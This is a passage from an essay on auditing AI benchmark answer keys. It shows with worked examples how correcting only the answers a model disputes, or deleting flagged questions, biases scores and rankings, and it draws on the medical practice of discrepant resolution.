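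However, the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a vote by GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). So it makes more sense to use a mixed panel to collect objections than to vote on them. Someone can then check each objection against a source or a calculation, which doesn't depend on the models' own judgments. The correlations come from models that judged without searching. Agents that read the same good source might share fewer mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured this.

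### Correcting only the answers that models dispute

An audit can distort a benchmark even if every correction is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. Model A correctly answers 720 of the other 900 questions. It also correctly answers 60 of the faulty ones but is marked wrong, and on the remaining 40 it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. It scores 76% when it should score 78%.

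Now suppose people review only the 240 questions on which Model A disagrees with the key. They correct all 60 faults that lower the model's score but never look at the 40 that raise it. The score rises to 82%. It was two points too low before the audit and is four points too high afterwards.

In general, let s be the share of all questions that are sound and the model gets right, a the share where its correct answer is marked wrong because of a wrong key, and b the share where its wrong answer is marked correct because of a wrong key. The original score is s + b, and the true score is s + a. The one-sided correction raises the score to s + a + b, which is too high by b. If b is more than half of a, the corrected score is further from the true score than the original was.

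Rankings can be wrong too. Suppose Model B also gets 720 sound questions right and gives the right answer on the same 60 faulty ones. Of the remaining 40, it gives the right answer on 30 and some other wrong answer on the last ten.

| | Original key | Corrected where Model A objects | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 82% | 78% |
| Model B | 72% | 78% | 81% |

Model B is better, but the partly corrected benchmark still puts Model A four points ahead. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* warned in 2022 that cleaning a benchmark with a model may favour the models most similar to it. If reviewers had also checked where Model B disagreed with the key, they would have found all the remaining faults, because Model B never repeats the key's mistake on those 40 questions. Real models share more of their errors, so checking a second model's disagreements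 could still miss some faults.

*RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, and corrected every label that disagreed with the new one. The number of models' "yes" answers counted as correct fell significantly, so models had been getting credit for matching wrong labels. An audit that checked only the answers marked wrong would have missed those labels.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* is more exposed to this problem. A panel of models flagged suspicious items in a test of word meanings, and three lexicographers reviewed them, changing 211 labels and removing 56 items. The lexicographers' decisions may all be sound, but they cover only the items the panel flagged. The paper mentions that an earlier audit of another dataset added a control sample.

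Medical researchers call this mistake discrepant resolution. When a new diagnostic test disagreed with an imperfect standard test, they traditionally used a third test on those cases alone. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain that this doesn't automatically remove the bias, and recommend also retesting some cases on which the first two tests agree. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to the practice and its problems. In a recent evaluation of a respiratory test, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers still didn't reclassify any results, partly because they had retested only the disagreements.

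The same remedy works for benchmarks. In the example, Model A agrees with the key on 760 questions, of which 40 are faulty. A reviewer who read a random 300 of these would expect to find about 16 faults, which would put the total between 25 and 65. That is precise enough to show that the 82% is too high, but many of the faulty questions would remain. To rank models fairly, people can check every question in a random sample of the whole benchmark and score the models on that sample alone. With 300 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, so the sample could not reliably rank models with close scores.

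### Deleting disputed questions

Deleting flagged questions takes less work than correcting them, but it can make a benchmark easier. Suppose a benchmark has 900 sound questions, 700 ordinary and 200 hard, and a model correctly answers 90% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its score is 76.7%. An auditor wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the hard ones, perhaps because it can't find evidence for the listed answers or reaches different ones. Deleting all the flagged questions raises the score to about 80%. If the model had failed all the deleted hard questions, which is likely when the auditor resembles the model, the score rises to 82%.

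Training pipelines also lose hard questions when they keep only those an agent can solve. CMASS kept 80 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus because it required evidence in ClimbMix for every condition. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that this selection can change the mix and difficulty of the tasks. Auditors can reduce such losses by deleting only questions with a confirmed fault and labelling other suspect questions as disputed, so developers can report scores with and without the disputed ones.

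Publishing the evidence for each change lets other people reverse a bad correction or deletion. CMASS's internal records are a good model because they include the original and revised question, the quotations, the rival answers the agents considered, the search history and the human decision. But a public record also puts the corrected answers on the web, where later agents may find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that dataset hosts require registration and forbid redistribution, and the same restrictions could cover the record of corrections.
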